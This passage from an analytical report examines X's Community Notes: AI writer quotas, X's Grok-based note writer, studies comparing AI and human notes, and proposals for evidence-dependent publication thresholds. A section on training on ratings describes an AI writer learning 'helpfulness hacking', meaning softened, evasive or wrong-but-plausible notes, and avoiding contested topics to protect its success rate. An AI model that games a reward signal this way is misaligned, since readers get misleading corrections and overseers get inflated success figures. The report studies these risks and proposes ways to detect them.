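A writer with a hit rate of 5% can write 15 notes a day, rising to 50 at 10%, 200 at 15%, and the maximum of 500 at 20% or more. The main version of the hit rate calculation covers the past 14 days and leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings, so writers aren't penalised much when too few people rate their notes. A deadlocked note usually has at least ten ratings, so it counts as a failure.

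By a similar measure, human writers average only 1.4%, since 10.4% of their notes become Helpful and 9.0% become Not Helpful. The quota holds AI writers to a much higher standard, which protects raters from having to review many poor notes but also penalizes AI writers for covering contested subjects.

Suppose an AI writer has a hit rate of 20% on scams and fake images and 5% on election claims. If it writes only about scams and fake images, it can submit 500 notes a day, for a net gain of 100 Helpful notes. If it divides its notes equally between the two subjects, its overall hit rate falls to 12.5% and its limit falls to 125 notes a day. It then has a net gain of about three Helpful notes on elections, but its net gain on scams and fake images falls from 100 to about 13.

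A developer can avoid this by running a separate account for elections, but at a 5% hit rate that account could submit only 15 notes a day. X could also calculate hit rates separately by subject, or exclude from the calculation notes that raters on one side strongly support and raters on the other side reject. Excluding these notes would be risky, because writers could then submit partisan attacks without lowering their quota.

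### X's own AI writer

The largest user of the interface is X itself. In June 2026 its Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. Counting every AI writer, 59% of posts with a published note had one written by AI. By October it was clear that X ran the six dominant accounts, although Indicator had reported in May that power over notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

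X published 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, and the additional notes seem mostly to supplement human work. Of the posts with a published note in June, 42% had notes proposed only by AI and 30% had notes proposed only by humans.

The Community Writer works in four stages. First, a model predicts whether a post will receive a published note from anyone, using the post's text, its audience and how notes on the author's earlier posts fared. It discards 83% of posts on the XXL feed. Two versions of Grok then research the remaining posts and draft notes. One is a general model with detailed instructions, and the other was trained further on Community Notes data.

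Next, several filters reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. One predicts whether raters will find the draft helpful, and another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. Finally, once a submitted note has three ratings, a deletion model checks its ratings every minute. The model counts ratings separately for raters with negative, near-zero and positive viewpoint factors, and withdraws notes that are unlikely to become Helpful.

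This is a sensible way to save raters' time. In June, 54% of notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, and ten is effectively the minimum for publication. But most of these stages also steer the writer away from deadlocks. When X trains the first model, it counts a post whose accurate notes all deadlocked as one that did not need an attempt. A politician whose supporters reliably reject corrections could therefore receive fewer corrections over time. The deletion model could also withdraw an accurate note after a few ratings that split along political lines.

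The design limits this somewhat, because the first model doesn't screen posts in the Small feed, where many users have asked for a note, and the helpfulness filter becomes more lenient as demand rises. Miller and colleagues don't report how many accurate political notes the system skips, rejects or deletes, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Whether AI notes do better

Two studies compare AI and human notes, and their results seem at first to conflict. R Street Institute, a think tank, analysed all 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, including 31,464 from 24 AI accounts. Li and Bakker built their own AI note writer, ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

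| Measure | Study | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | R Street | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Ratings used per published note | R Street | 304 | 908 |
| Published | Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Marked Not Helpful | Li and Bakker | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median number of ratings | Li and Bakker | 22 | 51 |
| Published, among notes with at least 30 ratings | Li and Bakker | 27.9% | 27.0% |

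The choice of posts probably explains much of the gap R Street found. AI writers work from posts where users have already requested a note, while people can write about any post. Human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's study succeeded about twice as often as human notes in general. R Street's human total also includes notes that call a post "not misleading", and X doesn't display those notes. They make up 17.6% of the total, and without them the human publication rate would be nearly 11%.

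In Li and Bakker's study, AI notes were at a disadvantage because they came later. On posts with both AI and human notes, two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI ones and had more time to gather ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the difference in publication rates disappeared, and AI notes were much less likely than human notes to be rejected.

Li and Bakker also looked at 108,169 individual ratings to see how each side responded.

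| Raters | AI notes rated Helpful | Human notes rated Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

AI notes did better than human notes with every group, but their advantage was smallest among right-leaning raters and shrank with partisanship. Li and Bakker's fitted equation predicts that the advantage disappears at a viewpoint factor of about 0.55 on the right and 1.0 on the left, and that raters further right than 0.55 prefer human notes. The equation fits one smooth curve to all raters, so it is least reliable at the extremes. Still, strongly partisan raters are the most likely to resist a correction of their own side.

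AI notes have a smaller advantage in direct comparisons. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time. When the ratings differed, they favored the AI note 54.4% of the time. But when every post counted equally, the AI note had the higher note intercept in only 46.4% of pairs.

The reasons raters gave suggest that tone and sources explain the difference in ratings. On posts with both kinds of note, raters were less likely to call the AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3% of eligible ratings) and more likely to credit them with good sources (58.2% against 51.2%). They called the two kinds incorrect about equally often. The AI writer's clearest weakness was judging whether a post needed a note, and it sometimes corrected jokes and opinions. R Street found the same problem among AI writers generally.

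### Results on political topics

AI writers also do better than people on politics in R Street's data, where 15.8% of their political notes were published, compared with 5.7% of human ones. On war and conflict, the figures were 13.2% and 7.1%. R Street identified topics by searching the notes for words, so a note about a fake photograph of a senator would probably count as political even if neither party objected to it. The comparison has the same problem with the choice of posts as R Street's overall figures.

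Li and Bakker estimated how much more favourably a rater in the middle of the viewpoint line would rate an AI-written note than a human-written one. For politics and elections, the difference was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the average across all topics. It was larger for health (0.17) and smaller for international conflicts (0.07). They did not separate corrections of left-leaning posts from corrections of right-leaning ones, so their results can't show whether either side became more willing to accept corrections of its own claims.

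Even if the gain applied fully to such corrections, it would rarely end a deadlock. AI notes gained about six percentage points among right-leaning raters. In the earlier two-camp example, a note with unanimous support from the first camp and 30% approval from the second had an intercept of 0.15. Adding six points to the second camp's approval would raise the intercept to 0.18, but publication would require 80% approval from that camp. Better wording might help some notes more than this average suggests, but the note in the example would need a gain of 50 points.

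R Street's figures also suggest that many AI notes meet partisan resistance. R Street divided the AI notes without a verdict into 7,040 that had too few ratings and a second group that a filter had blocked because their ratings were polarised. By subtraction, the second group has about 15,500 notes, roughly half of all the notes the AI accounts wrote. This probably overstates the number of deadlocks, because R Street says that some of these notes may have had raters from only one side, and figures from Miller and colleagues suggest that a lack of ratings is a more common problem. R Street's often-quoted 88.8% success rate for AI notes leaves out both groups.

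Most election falsehoods still went without a note during the 2026 midterms, when AI was writing most published notes. NewsGuard, which tracks false claims online, found notes on only 13 of the posts it had identified as spreading false claims about the vote, leaving 93.1% without one, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026). Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026) quotes Will Oremus of The Atlantic as writing that the programme was failing to address most election falsehoods even with AI writers.

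### A bot for the midterms

DiResta (2026) describes what goes wrong in more detail in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, built an AI bot that writes notes to correct them. The bot looks for note requests about US elections and uses several models to choose posts, draft notes and check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before the bot submits it.

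The first difficulty was reaching the evidence. State and local government websites and social networks often block automated visitors. If an election official explains an incident on Facebook, the bot may not be able to read the explanation until a journalist or fact-checker repeats it on a site the bot can open. The bot could read posts on X only if DiResta paid for access or for Grok. X's own writer can search all public posts, so independent writers start with less evidence or higher costs.

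Some election claims are easy to check, such as when polling places close. Rumours about a new incident are harder, because somebody with direct knowledge has to find out what happened and publish it. On election day, the officials who could do this are busy running the election. In 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA did it instead, through a website called Rumor Control that quickly answered viral claims, such as the claim that marker pens spoiled ballots. A similar site that allowed automated access would make an AI writer's work much easier.

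Better access would not solve the second difficulty, which is getting raters to agree. DiResta found that an accurate, neutrally worded note might still not appear. Even plentiful official evidence may not be enough, as when human and AI notes on the Los Angeles vote count both failed. DiResta still values the consensus rule because people who distrust institutions may take a correction from the crowd seriously. But she concludes that well-supported corrections on intensely partisan subjects often don't appear.

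### Combining existing notes

A deadlocked post often has many competing notes, and one of them may contain a source or an explanation that the others lack. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) combines them using a language model, which drafts new candidates from the notes people have proposed. A second model predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate each candidate, and the system chooses the one with the broadest predicted appeal.

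De and colleagues asked recruited participants to compare these Supernotes with the best existing notes on the same posts. Participants rated the Supernotes as more helpful and better on source quality, clarity, coverage, context and tone. When they had to pick one note, they usually chose the Supernote. The Supernotes also scored higher when the researchers ran the participants' ratings through the Community Notes algorithm, so their appeal was not limited to one side.

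This is encouraging evidence that a synthesis can appeal to both sides without leaving out information, since participants thought the Supernotes covered more. But study participants judge whatever the researchers show them, while contributors on X choose what to rate, and some try to block notes on their allies' posts. Li and Bakker add that participants in such experiments may respond partly to what they think the researchers want.

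X has tried a related idea on the live platform. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which begin when a top writer flags a post. An AI system reads the post, the replies and any existing notes, then drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words, and the system revises it. The system readily replaces a version that raters find unhelpful but rarely changes one that has reached Helpful status.

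Written suggestions could help with a deadlock because they show why people object. If side B's raters say that a note insults the post's author, the system can remove the insult. If they say only that the official count is fraudulent, no accurate revision is likely to satisfy them.

### The danger of training on ratings

An AI writer can go beyond choosing among drafts and learn from ratings directly. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback:

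1. A model predicts how raters with various viewpoints would rate a draft.
2. The system uses these predictions to calculate the note intercept the draft would probably receive.
3. Training makes the writer more likely to produce drafts with high predicted intercepts.

The method rewards notes that people on both sides approve of, and accuracy matters only to the extent that it affects their approval. Li and colleagues, who include members of X's Community Notes team, warn that a writer could learn "helpfulness hacking", producing notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They also expect a writer that only maximises the predicted score to develop a bland, inoffensive style.

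One-sided misinformation also makes it likely that every note will be true but fewer will correct anything. Suppose a photograph of discarded envelopes leads to a false claim that officials threw away votes. The table shows three possible notes with invented ratings, using the earlier model of two equal camps.

| Possible note | Helpful ratings from side A | Helpful ratings from side B | Note intercept | Refutes the claim? |
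|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is a lie. Nobody threw away any votes. | 100% | 30% | 0.15 | Yes |
| These envelopes are empty. Staff had already removed and counted the ballots, as the county's log shows. | 100% | 60% | 0.30 | Yes |
| Election offices follow state rules for storing and discarding materials. | 90% | 90% | 0.40 | No |

A writer trained on predicted intercepts would learn to prefer the third note, the only one X would publish. Every sentence in it is true, but a reader could finish it still believing that officials had destroyed votes.

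The writer could also learn to avoid the subject. If no draft about the envelopes is likely to succeed, the surest way to keep its success rate high is to write about something else. Avoidance doesn't require training. Li and Bakker told their writer to prefer writing nothing when unsure, and it classified 29% of the posts it was given as needing no note. People later wrote notes on 39% of those posts, and X published a human note on about 8% of them.

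According to Miller and colleagues, X has already trained one of the Community Writer's two drafting models on what people had found helpful, and its helpfulness filter on similar data. They don't publish the exact reward used in training or an independent assessment of the notes' accuracy. They cite a 2024 study in which 97% of notes on Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but it came before AI writers.

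Li and colleagues suggest rewarding unusual approaches as well as high predicted scores, so that the writer keeps trying new ways to explain a correction. They also propose giving raters more help, such as one AI system that criticises a note's evidence and another that defends it. Neither idea directly rewards a writer for refuting a false claim. A platform could require every draft to answer the post's main claim and then train only on how well the draft does so, but it would need independent checkers to enforce this. ClaimOpinion overlaps partly with this approach, but it learned from raters' tags and so may miss the same problems they do.

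### Telling agreement from softening

Defenders of training on ratings can point to the second envelope note, which refutes the claim as clearly as the first but gains support because it leaves out the accusation and explains what the photograph shows. Some people reject corrections because of how they are written. A writer that learns to avoid this would reveal agreement that careless wording had hidden, and the rule would be working as its designers intended.

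Some evidence suggests that AI notes did not gain approval by being evasive. In Li and Bakker's study, raters said that AI notes addressed the post's claim about as often as human notes did, and R Street found that AI notes did slightly better on this point. However, Li and Bakker gave their AI writer instructions and did not train it on ratings, so their results can't show what such training would do. R Street's data ended before the period in which Miller and colleagues measured the trained model.

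X could run a better test using its own procedures. On a random 10% of posts, the Community Writer could submit two notes, one from the general version of Grok and one from the version with extra training. Independent checkers who didn't know which model wrote each note could compare the pairs and record whether each note was accurate and whether it clearly said that the post's claim was false. If the trained model's notes got more approval from both sides and refuted false claims just as often, the extra training would have improved the wording. If they got more approval but refuted fewer false claims, the training would have taught the model to soften corrections.

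Wojcik and colleagues measured whether people still agreed with a misleading post after seeing a note. Researchers could repeat that survey with both models' notes, and report the results separately for people whose side the claim favoured, to see whether a note that raters liked also changed anyone's mind.

Neither test would detect avoidance, because both start from notes that the system chose to submit. Researchers would need a list of false claims from each side, compiled independently of X. They could then count how often the system attempted a correction, how often its filters rejected the draft, and how often it deleted the note after the first few ratings. If it gave up more often on one side's claims than on equally false and equally popular claims from the other, its high success rate would partly reflect the corrections it had stopped trying to make.

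## Lower thresholds for claims that can be checked

A better draft still has to reach the same score, whether it corrects an opinion or a vote count. A platform could require less agreement between the sides when a note relies on a public record that anyone can check, such as an election result or a court filing. Under this evidence-dependent threshold, a note needs a lower intercept when the evidence for its accuracy is stronger.

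X already varies its threshold and may require a higher one for a note that gets a surprising number of "Incorrect" ratings. No platform is known to lower the threshold for a note because a record supports it.

### Deriving the threshold from two costs

A platform can make two mistakes with a note: it can publish an inaccurate one or withhold an accurate one. Let *p* be the probability that the note is accurate, given everything the platform knows. The expected cost of publishing is (1 − *p*) times the cost of publishing an inaccurate note. The expected cost of withholding is *p* times the cost of withholding an accurate one. Publishing is therefore the better choice when:

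*p* > cost of publishing an inaccurate note / (cost of publishing an inaccurate note + cost of withholding an accurate note)

If publishing an inaccurate note is as bad as withholding an accurate one, the platform should publish any note that is more likely than not to be accurate. If it is four times as bad, the probability of accuracy, *p*, must exceed 0.8, and if it is nine times as bad, 0.9. Wojcik and colleagues considered publishing a bad note the worse mistake, which implies a cut-off above 0.5. But X's threshold of 0.40 is a score, not a probability, so it doesn't correspond to any particular ratio of harms.

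De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) wrote *The trust-consensus paradox* for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. They read the 25 notes with the most votes in their data on the 2024 US elections and judged that 11 were accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two. For a realistic example based on this review, suppose a divisive election note has a 44% chance of being accurate, or odds of 11 to 14. If publishing an inaccurate note is four times as bad as withholding an accurate one, the platform should withhold the note.

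Now a checker opens the record that the note cites and finds that it supports the note. Suppose checkers find this support for 95% of accurate notes and 5% of inaccurate ones. The finding is 19 times as likely if the note is accurate, so it multiplies the odds by 19. The odds become 209 to 14, a probability of 94%, so the platform should publish the note.

A simpler check might only ask whether the note links to an official website. If 90% of accurate notes and 30% of inaccurate ones pass, passing triples the odds that a note is accurate, to 33 to 14. That is a probability of about 0.7, still below 0.8. The platform needs to know what the record says, because a link alone is much weaker evidence that the note is accurate.

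To turn this into a threshold, the platform also needs to know how a note's intercept relates to its chance of being accurate. Suppose 44% of notes with an intercept of 0.15 are accurate, 80% of those with an intercept of 0.40 are, and each equal step up in intercept multiplies the odds of accuracy by the same amount. The last column of the table uses the earlier two-camp example, in which everyone in the first camp marks the note Helpful.

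| Records check multiplies the odds by | Publication threshold | Helpful ratings needed from the second camp |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.40 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.23 | 46% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 25% |
| 19 | −0.05 | None |

In the last row, the record outweighs even unanimous opposition from one camp, so the rule no longer requires any bridging. A platform could keep some bridging requirement by setting a floor of 0.10, which would require 20% approval from the second camp. X's separate limit on the viewpoint factor would still block a note that one camp unanimously likes and the other unanimously rejects.

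Multiplying the odds in this way counts some evidence twice, because the ratings already contain part of the information from the records check. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2025 study in which the odds of a Helpful judgement were 2.33 times higher when a note linked to an external source, so raters already give some credit for evidence. A platform could avoid the double counting by taking past notes with similar intercepts and comparing the accuracy of those that passed the check with those that failed.

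*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Digital Inventory of Cultural Heritage & Traditional Knowledge* (2026) proposes a similar system for an Indonesian archive. The archive would multiply the odds that a fact is correct by a credibility factor for each source, then publish the fact if its probability passed the threshold for its category. Sensitive subjects, such as rituals and sacred objects, would need a higher probability and at least two independent sources, or else go to a human reviewer. Many election claims are both easy to check and highly sensitive, so a platform that raised the threshold for sensitivity could cancel out the reduction for good evidence.

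### How the threshold depends on the number of ratings

X's present threshold takes no account of whether a record supports the note, but it does depend heavily on how many people have rated it. Laprevotte's formula for the note intercept, rearranged, gives the average surplus that a note with *k* ratings needs:

required average surplus = threshold × (1 + 8.97 / *k*)

The 8.97 is the model's penalty on intercepts (0.15) multiplied by the average number of ratings per note (about 60). The table shows the requirement at X's threshold and at two lower ones.

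| Ratings | Threshold of 0.40 | Threshold of 0.30 | Threshold of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Lowering the threshold modestly would greatly help a note that people like but few have rated. A note with an average surplus of 0.48 needs 45 ratings to reach 0.40 but only 15 to reach 0.30. Because ratings often stop within a day or so, a lower threshold could allow some of the 33.7% of notes in Laprevotte's refit that lacked only enough ratings to appear when they otherwise never would.

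This does not help a deadlocked note. If its average surplus is 0.15, its intercept approaches 0.15 as ratings arrive and never reaches even 0.20.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a way to remove the dependence on volume without choosing a new threshold. The rule publishes a note if its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has already published. It uses four measures for each side of the viewpoint line: total support, total opposition, the number of raters, and the number of strongly partisan raters (those with a viewpoint factor at least 0.35 from zero). Support and opposition count how far each rating is above or below that rater's usual level, up to a cap so that no single account dominates.

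A new note qualifies if it meets four conditions:

1. It does at least as well on all eight measures as five notes that X has published. Doing well means having more of everything except opposition.
2. No note that X has marked Not Helpful does at least as well as the new note on all eight.
3. Its total support reaches a minimum equal to about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still meet these conditions after one more opposing rating of the maximum strength from either side.

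The rule never uses the note intercept, so the penalty on notes with few ratings disappears. Another Helpful rating also can't hurt a note, though it sometimes can in X's core model. But the rule uses only ratings, so the precedents can be about any subject, and it treats a note that cites a county's records exactly like one that cites a blog.

Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying X's public data in the order the ratings arrived. Notes written before 10 November 2025 supplied the precedents, and the test covered 857,256 notes created between then and 30 August 2026. X had published 91,670 of these. The rule would have published 105,019, including 69,074 that X had also published and 35,945 new ones. Adding the new ones to X's own choices would have meant 39.2% more published notes. For notes that both systems published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours.

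The added notes had a median of 50 ratings, and X later marked only 31 of them Not Helpful. Laprevotte judged their quality using population-sampled ratings, which the rule had not used, and counted only notes with at least three such ratings. Of the sampled Helpful and Not Helpful votes on the added notes, 85.8% were Helpful, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published, a difference that chance could explain.

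### Comparison with a lower threshold

Laprevotte also compared the rule with simpler changes that would publish about as many extra notes. One lowered the core model's threshold, and another reduced its penalty on intercepts. A third adjusted the threshold of the Gaussian scorer, which X sets at 0.51 on the scorer's own scale. According to de la Fuente and colleagues, X launched this scorer as a pilot after public criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

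| Change | When the decision is made | Notes added | Helpful share of sampled votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent rule | As ratings arrive | 35,945 | 85.8% |
| Core threshold lowered to 0.31 | As ratings arrive | 37,401 | 83.8% |
| Core penalty reduced from 0.15 to 0.05 | As ratings arrive | 36,671 | 81.3% |
| Precedent rule | When the status locks | 22,351 | 91.0% |
| Core threshold lowered to 0.32 | When the status locks | 23,102 | 85.1% |
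| Core penalty reduced from 0.15 to 0.05 | When the status locks | 23,911 | 84.7% |
| Gaussian threshold adjusted | When the status locks | 22,533 | 87.5% |

The two methods mostly added different notes. Among notes that only one method added, those from the precedent rule scored 3.4 percentage points higher than those from the lower core threshold in the replay, and 7.9 points higher when both methods waited for the lock.

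The Gaussian scorer compares better with the precedent rule than the table implies. Notes added only by the Gaussian scorer scored 2.1 points higher than notes added only by the precedent rule. The precedent rule has the better overall score because only 5.5% of the notes it alone added had enough sampled votes to count, so its score is based mostly on notes that both methods added. The test also used rebuilt versions of X's scorers, and the rebuilt core model approved only 59.7% of the notes that X's core model had published.

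Simply lowering the threshold to 0.31 gave encouraging results. Most randomly chosen contributors found the extra notes helpful, which suggests that X could publish many notes that narrowly miss the current threshold without a large drop in quality. But their votes measure whether people find a note helpful, and Laprevotte did not check whether the added notes were accurate.

Truong and colleagues found something similar in the mildest version of their simulation. The 30–40% of published notes that fell short of X's standard lowered average helpfulness by only about 1%, so most of them must have narrowly missed it. But when a quarter of raters deliberately marked down helpful notes from one side, the published notes from that side were 55% less helpful than they should have been.

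### Weaknesses of the precedent rule

The 35,945 additions scored about five points lower than X's publications as a whole. X's core model had firmly rejected about 36% of them. Of those that the rule accepted before the status lock, 34.1% no longer qualified by the time of the lock and would stay visible unless X rechecked them. Rechecking them all would leave the 22,351 notes in the table, which scored as well as X's own publications. An offline test also can't measure how publishing a note earlier would change its later ratings.

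The most serious weakness is that coordinated groups could get notes published more easily. In simulated attacks, five established accounts could get 17.7% of waiting notes published if X added the precedent rule to its core model, up from 4.0% without it. The rule also made blocking harder, so one established account could suppress only 5.6% of its targets instead of 24.4%. Laprevotte suggests also requiring a note to qualify without one of its supporting ratings. This would reduce the 17.7% to 11.9% but also cut the number of added notes to 19,927.

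A threshold that depends on evidence would face the same trade-off, because requiring less agreement also lets attackers fake it with fewer accounts. A records check would help only if attackers couldn't also control it.

### Near misses and deadlocks

These results concern notes that few people oppose. The median note that the precedent rule added had 6.4% of its ratings marked Not Helpful, compared with 15.0% for the 22,596 notes that X published but the rule would have left out. Used alone, the rule would be stricter on contested notes than X's current system, which is one reason Laprevotte recommends adding it to that system without replacing anything.

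This is because, under the first condition, a note can't have more opposition from either side than the precedents it beats, and the rule counts total opposition, not the average. A correction under a viral political post can collect hundreds of Not Helpful ratings from one side, so it would have to beat precedents that had become public despite similar opposition, and few of those are likely to exist.

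Laprevotte reports no separate results for political claims, and nobody appears to have tested an evidence-dependent threshold on any subject. The closest evidence is about which notes X's current system publishes. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams, compared with 7.4% about elections and 6.7% about immigration. It published only 0.45% of notes that split raters along political lines but not over trust in institutions.

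Slow ratings don't seem to explain the gap. In ISD's data, notes that appeared on political posts did so a median of 13.2 hours after the post, compared with 16.8 hours for other posts. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the difficulty with political content is getting a note to appear at all.

A single threshold for every subject would have to be much lower to change this. In the two-camp example, cutting the threshold from 0.40 to 0.31 lowers the approval required from the second camp from 80% to 62%. Publishing a note with 30% approval in that camp would require a threshold of 0.15, which would also publish a partisan attack with the same ratings. If X had published all 25 of the heavily rated election notes that ISD reviewed, 14 would have fallen short of ISD's standard, a pollution rate of 56%.

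The main argument for tying the reduction to evidence is that a records check can separate an accurate correction from an attack with the same ratings, which a uniform reduction cannot do. In the Los Angeles case, a threshold of 0.15 for notes that passed the check could have allowed an accurate note with 30% approval from conservative raters to be published. It is unknown whether any of the 51 accurate notes had that level of approval.

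Some false claims would remain uncorrected at any threshold because nobody proposes a note. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts with false claims about the identity of the man who tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Just over 20% had a visible note, and only about 15% of the others had a proposed note that X had not published. A lower threshold could have helped more in a similar sample of 50 posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Only 10% had a visible note, but half of the rest had at least one unpublished note.

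### True records that mislead

The Los Angeles rumour also shows how a careless records check could make matters worse. For sixty seconds, the Associated Press's feed showed about 24,000 new votes, none of them for Spencer Pratt. A note that reported this would have matched a record anyone could inspect, and one of the eight false notes could have cited that record. X's own drafting tool nearly made this mistake.

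The checker therefore has to establish whether the record can be used to test the claim in the post. The claim was that Pratt had received no votes in the update, so the relevant record was the county's count, not an incomplete copy of it. The checker also has to look at the right version. If a results page shows only running totals, the checker has to compare copies saved before and after a batch to find out how many votes a candidate gained in it.

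Selective citation is harder to catch. A note rebutting a post about rising crime could mislead by citing genuine figures from a single month in which crime fell. A platform could require the checker to read the surrounding data and any later correction, but this takes time and judgement. This requirement would also limit the lower threshold to narrow claims, such as whether a bill passed or how many votes a candidate received.

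Even an accurate and complete record may not help if the note doesn't address the post's main claim. The evasive note in the earlier envelope example could cite the state rules it mentions and pass a simple check. X's ClaimOpinion classifier, which screens AI writers, might catch some of these notes.

High ratings can't replace such a check. ISD's analysts read 50 of the notes with the most Helpful ratings and found that 64% cited a broad range of reliable references. They also found dozens of references to Kremlin-affiliated propaganda sites in notes that had reached Helpful status.

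### Who decides what is checkable

Someone has to decide which claims qualify for a lower threshold, and Community Notes was created partly to avoid that kind of authority. Baxter and colleagues recall in their interview that many people did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading.

Meta's fact-checking programme covers only claims the company considers "fact-checkable", and exempts opinion, posts without a verifiable claim and speech by politicians. Many politicians' claims are easy to verify, so exempting them was a policy choice. A lower threshold with similar exemptions could miss some of the most widely seen falsehoods.

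To limit the platform's discretion, raters from both sides could vote on a list of accepted kinds of record, such as certified vote totals and official transcripts of speeches, before anyone knew whose claims the records would contradict. People may find it easier to accept that a certified count settles a question about votes when no particular candidate is involved. The agreement would be fragile, because people who came to suspect the county of fraud could still reject its records. In Los Angeles, the count was also far from certified when the rumour spread, so a list limited to certified totals would not have covered the rumour.

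Even if the list is impartial, when one side makes more false claims about matters of record, more of the notes published under the lower threshold will correct that side. The misinformation would cause this imbalance, not the rule, but viewers on that side would see only that X had relaxed its standards and that their side received most of the new corrections. To help answer the charge of bias, checkers from both parties could regularly audit a random sample of notes about each side and report how often the records check had reached the wrong answer.

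### The risk to trust

De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that people trust Community Notes partly because notes appear only after broad agreement, so publishing more notes on controversial subjects could reduce trust in all notes. They call this the trust-consensus paradox.

The worry is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and report no experiment that varied how often people saw disputed notes. Twitter's early surveys don't settle the question because they measured belief in misleading posts, not trust in the programme over time.

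The wording around a note might also matter. X introduces notes by saying that readers "added context they thought people might want to know", which would mislead readers if most raters on one side had rejected the note. X could instead label such a note as relying on an official record and add that raters disagreed about showing it. It could show these notes to a random group of users, then ask people on the corrected side whether they believed the note and how much they trusted other notes afterwards. If trust in ordinary notes fell, X would have to count that as a drawback of the lower threshold.

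### Recommendations to Meta

None of the main outside reviews recommends a threshold that depends on the evidence, though some of their proposals would have a similar effect. Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out of the programme. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), the Board advised Meta to stay out of countries in crisis or protracted conflict, and not to launch before a major election where the risks are significant and Meta's safeguards can't contain them.

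The Board acknowledged that the small number of published notes may result from "intentionally high consensus and sourcing thresholds" meant to protect quality and legitimacy. It did not ask Meta to lower them, but its opinion describes a "fast lane" suggested by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, an association of fact-checking organisations. A platform might approve certified fact-checkers' notes automatically, give their votes more weight or have them check one another's notes.

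Automatic approval would remove the threshold based on who wrote the note, regardless of the evidence it cited. It would break deadlocks, but it would also restore the arrangement that many conservatives distrusted. Having fact-checkers review one another's notes is closer to a records check, and a platform could combine it with a lower threshold that still required some approval from both sides. After the Board published its opinion, EFCSN (2026) urged Meta to adopt a hybrid model that puts factual accuracy first.

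ISD also favours hybrid models that combine professional rigour with the reach of volunteers. It recommends recruiting and keeping more contributors, publishing data and code, and letting readers judge the evidence for themselves. More contributors would reduce the shortage of ratings, but ISD doesn't say how a hybrid system should treat a note that one side rejects.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, came closest to proposing a threshold that varies with how much harm a claim could do. In its submission to the Board, it asked for a fast track, involving experts, for critical threats to the information environment. It also asked for a harms framework, because Community Notes treats all posts equally while fact-checkers choose claims mainly by how much harm they could do. Full Fact's tools narrow more than 200,000 potential claims a day to about 30, and a model then predicts which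 of those could cause the most harm.

In the formula above, a harms framework would give more weight to the harm of withholding an accurate note. Consider a false claim about where to vote, posted the day before an election. If leaving it uncorrected is as bad as publishing an inaccurate note, the required probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The note in the example that passed only the cheaper check, with a 70% chance of being accurate, would then qualify. X used to collect some of the information needed for this by asking contributors whether a misleading post could do "considerable harm" or "little harm". According to Full Fact, it removed the question in 2024.

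Full Fact also recommends using AI to merge unpublished notes on the same subject, much as the Supernotes system does. Merging notes would leave the threshold unchanged.

Meta's June 2026 reply to the Board, *Community Notes PAO*, says the company is implementing the recommendation on expansion "in part" and will consider the Board's criteria as it enters new countries. It mentions no change to the level of agreement a note needs before it appears.

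## Asking separately whether a note is accurate and whether it is helpful

A platform could require as much agreement between the sides as before, but on a narrower question, such as whether a note is accurate. A note is accurate if its statements are true and leave readers with no false impression. It is helpful if it gives readers of a particular post something they need, in a form they can use. X's contributors give one rating that covers both, so a rating of Not Helpful could mean that the note is false, that it misses the point, or that the rater doesn't want it under an ally's post.

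A platform that asked about accuracy separately could distinguish a dispute over facts from a dispute over wording. It could then require the two sides to agree only on the wording, and could settle the facts in some other way.

### Accurate notes that don't help, and welcome notes that are wrong

The rumour that Spencer Pratt received none of 24,000 new votes shows how the two judgements can differ. A note saying that the county had until 3 July to submit its results would have been accurate but irrelevant. A note saying "Only an idiot would believe this, Pratt gained 21,870 votes" would have been accurate and relevant, but conservative raters could fairly have rejected it for the insult.

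The algorithm can also make the opposite mistake and approve a false note because both sides like it. Suppose a note had said that a county clerk's typing error briefly set Pratt's votes to zero, when the zero actually came from a news feed. Conservatives might have liked the note for acknowledging an official error, and liberals for denying fraud.

Notes can also mislead by leaving something out. DW's *Are X's community notes fueling misinformation?* discusses a note about the legal training of Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert. She had told Vanity Fair that she never took the bar exam, but she studied law and has published on international law. DW concluded that notes "often fail to paint the whole picture".

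### What X's reason tags record

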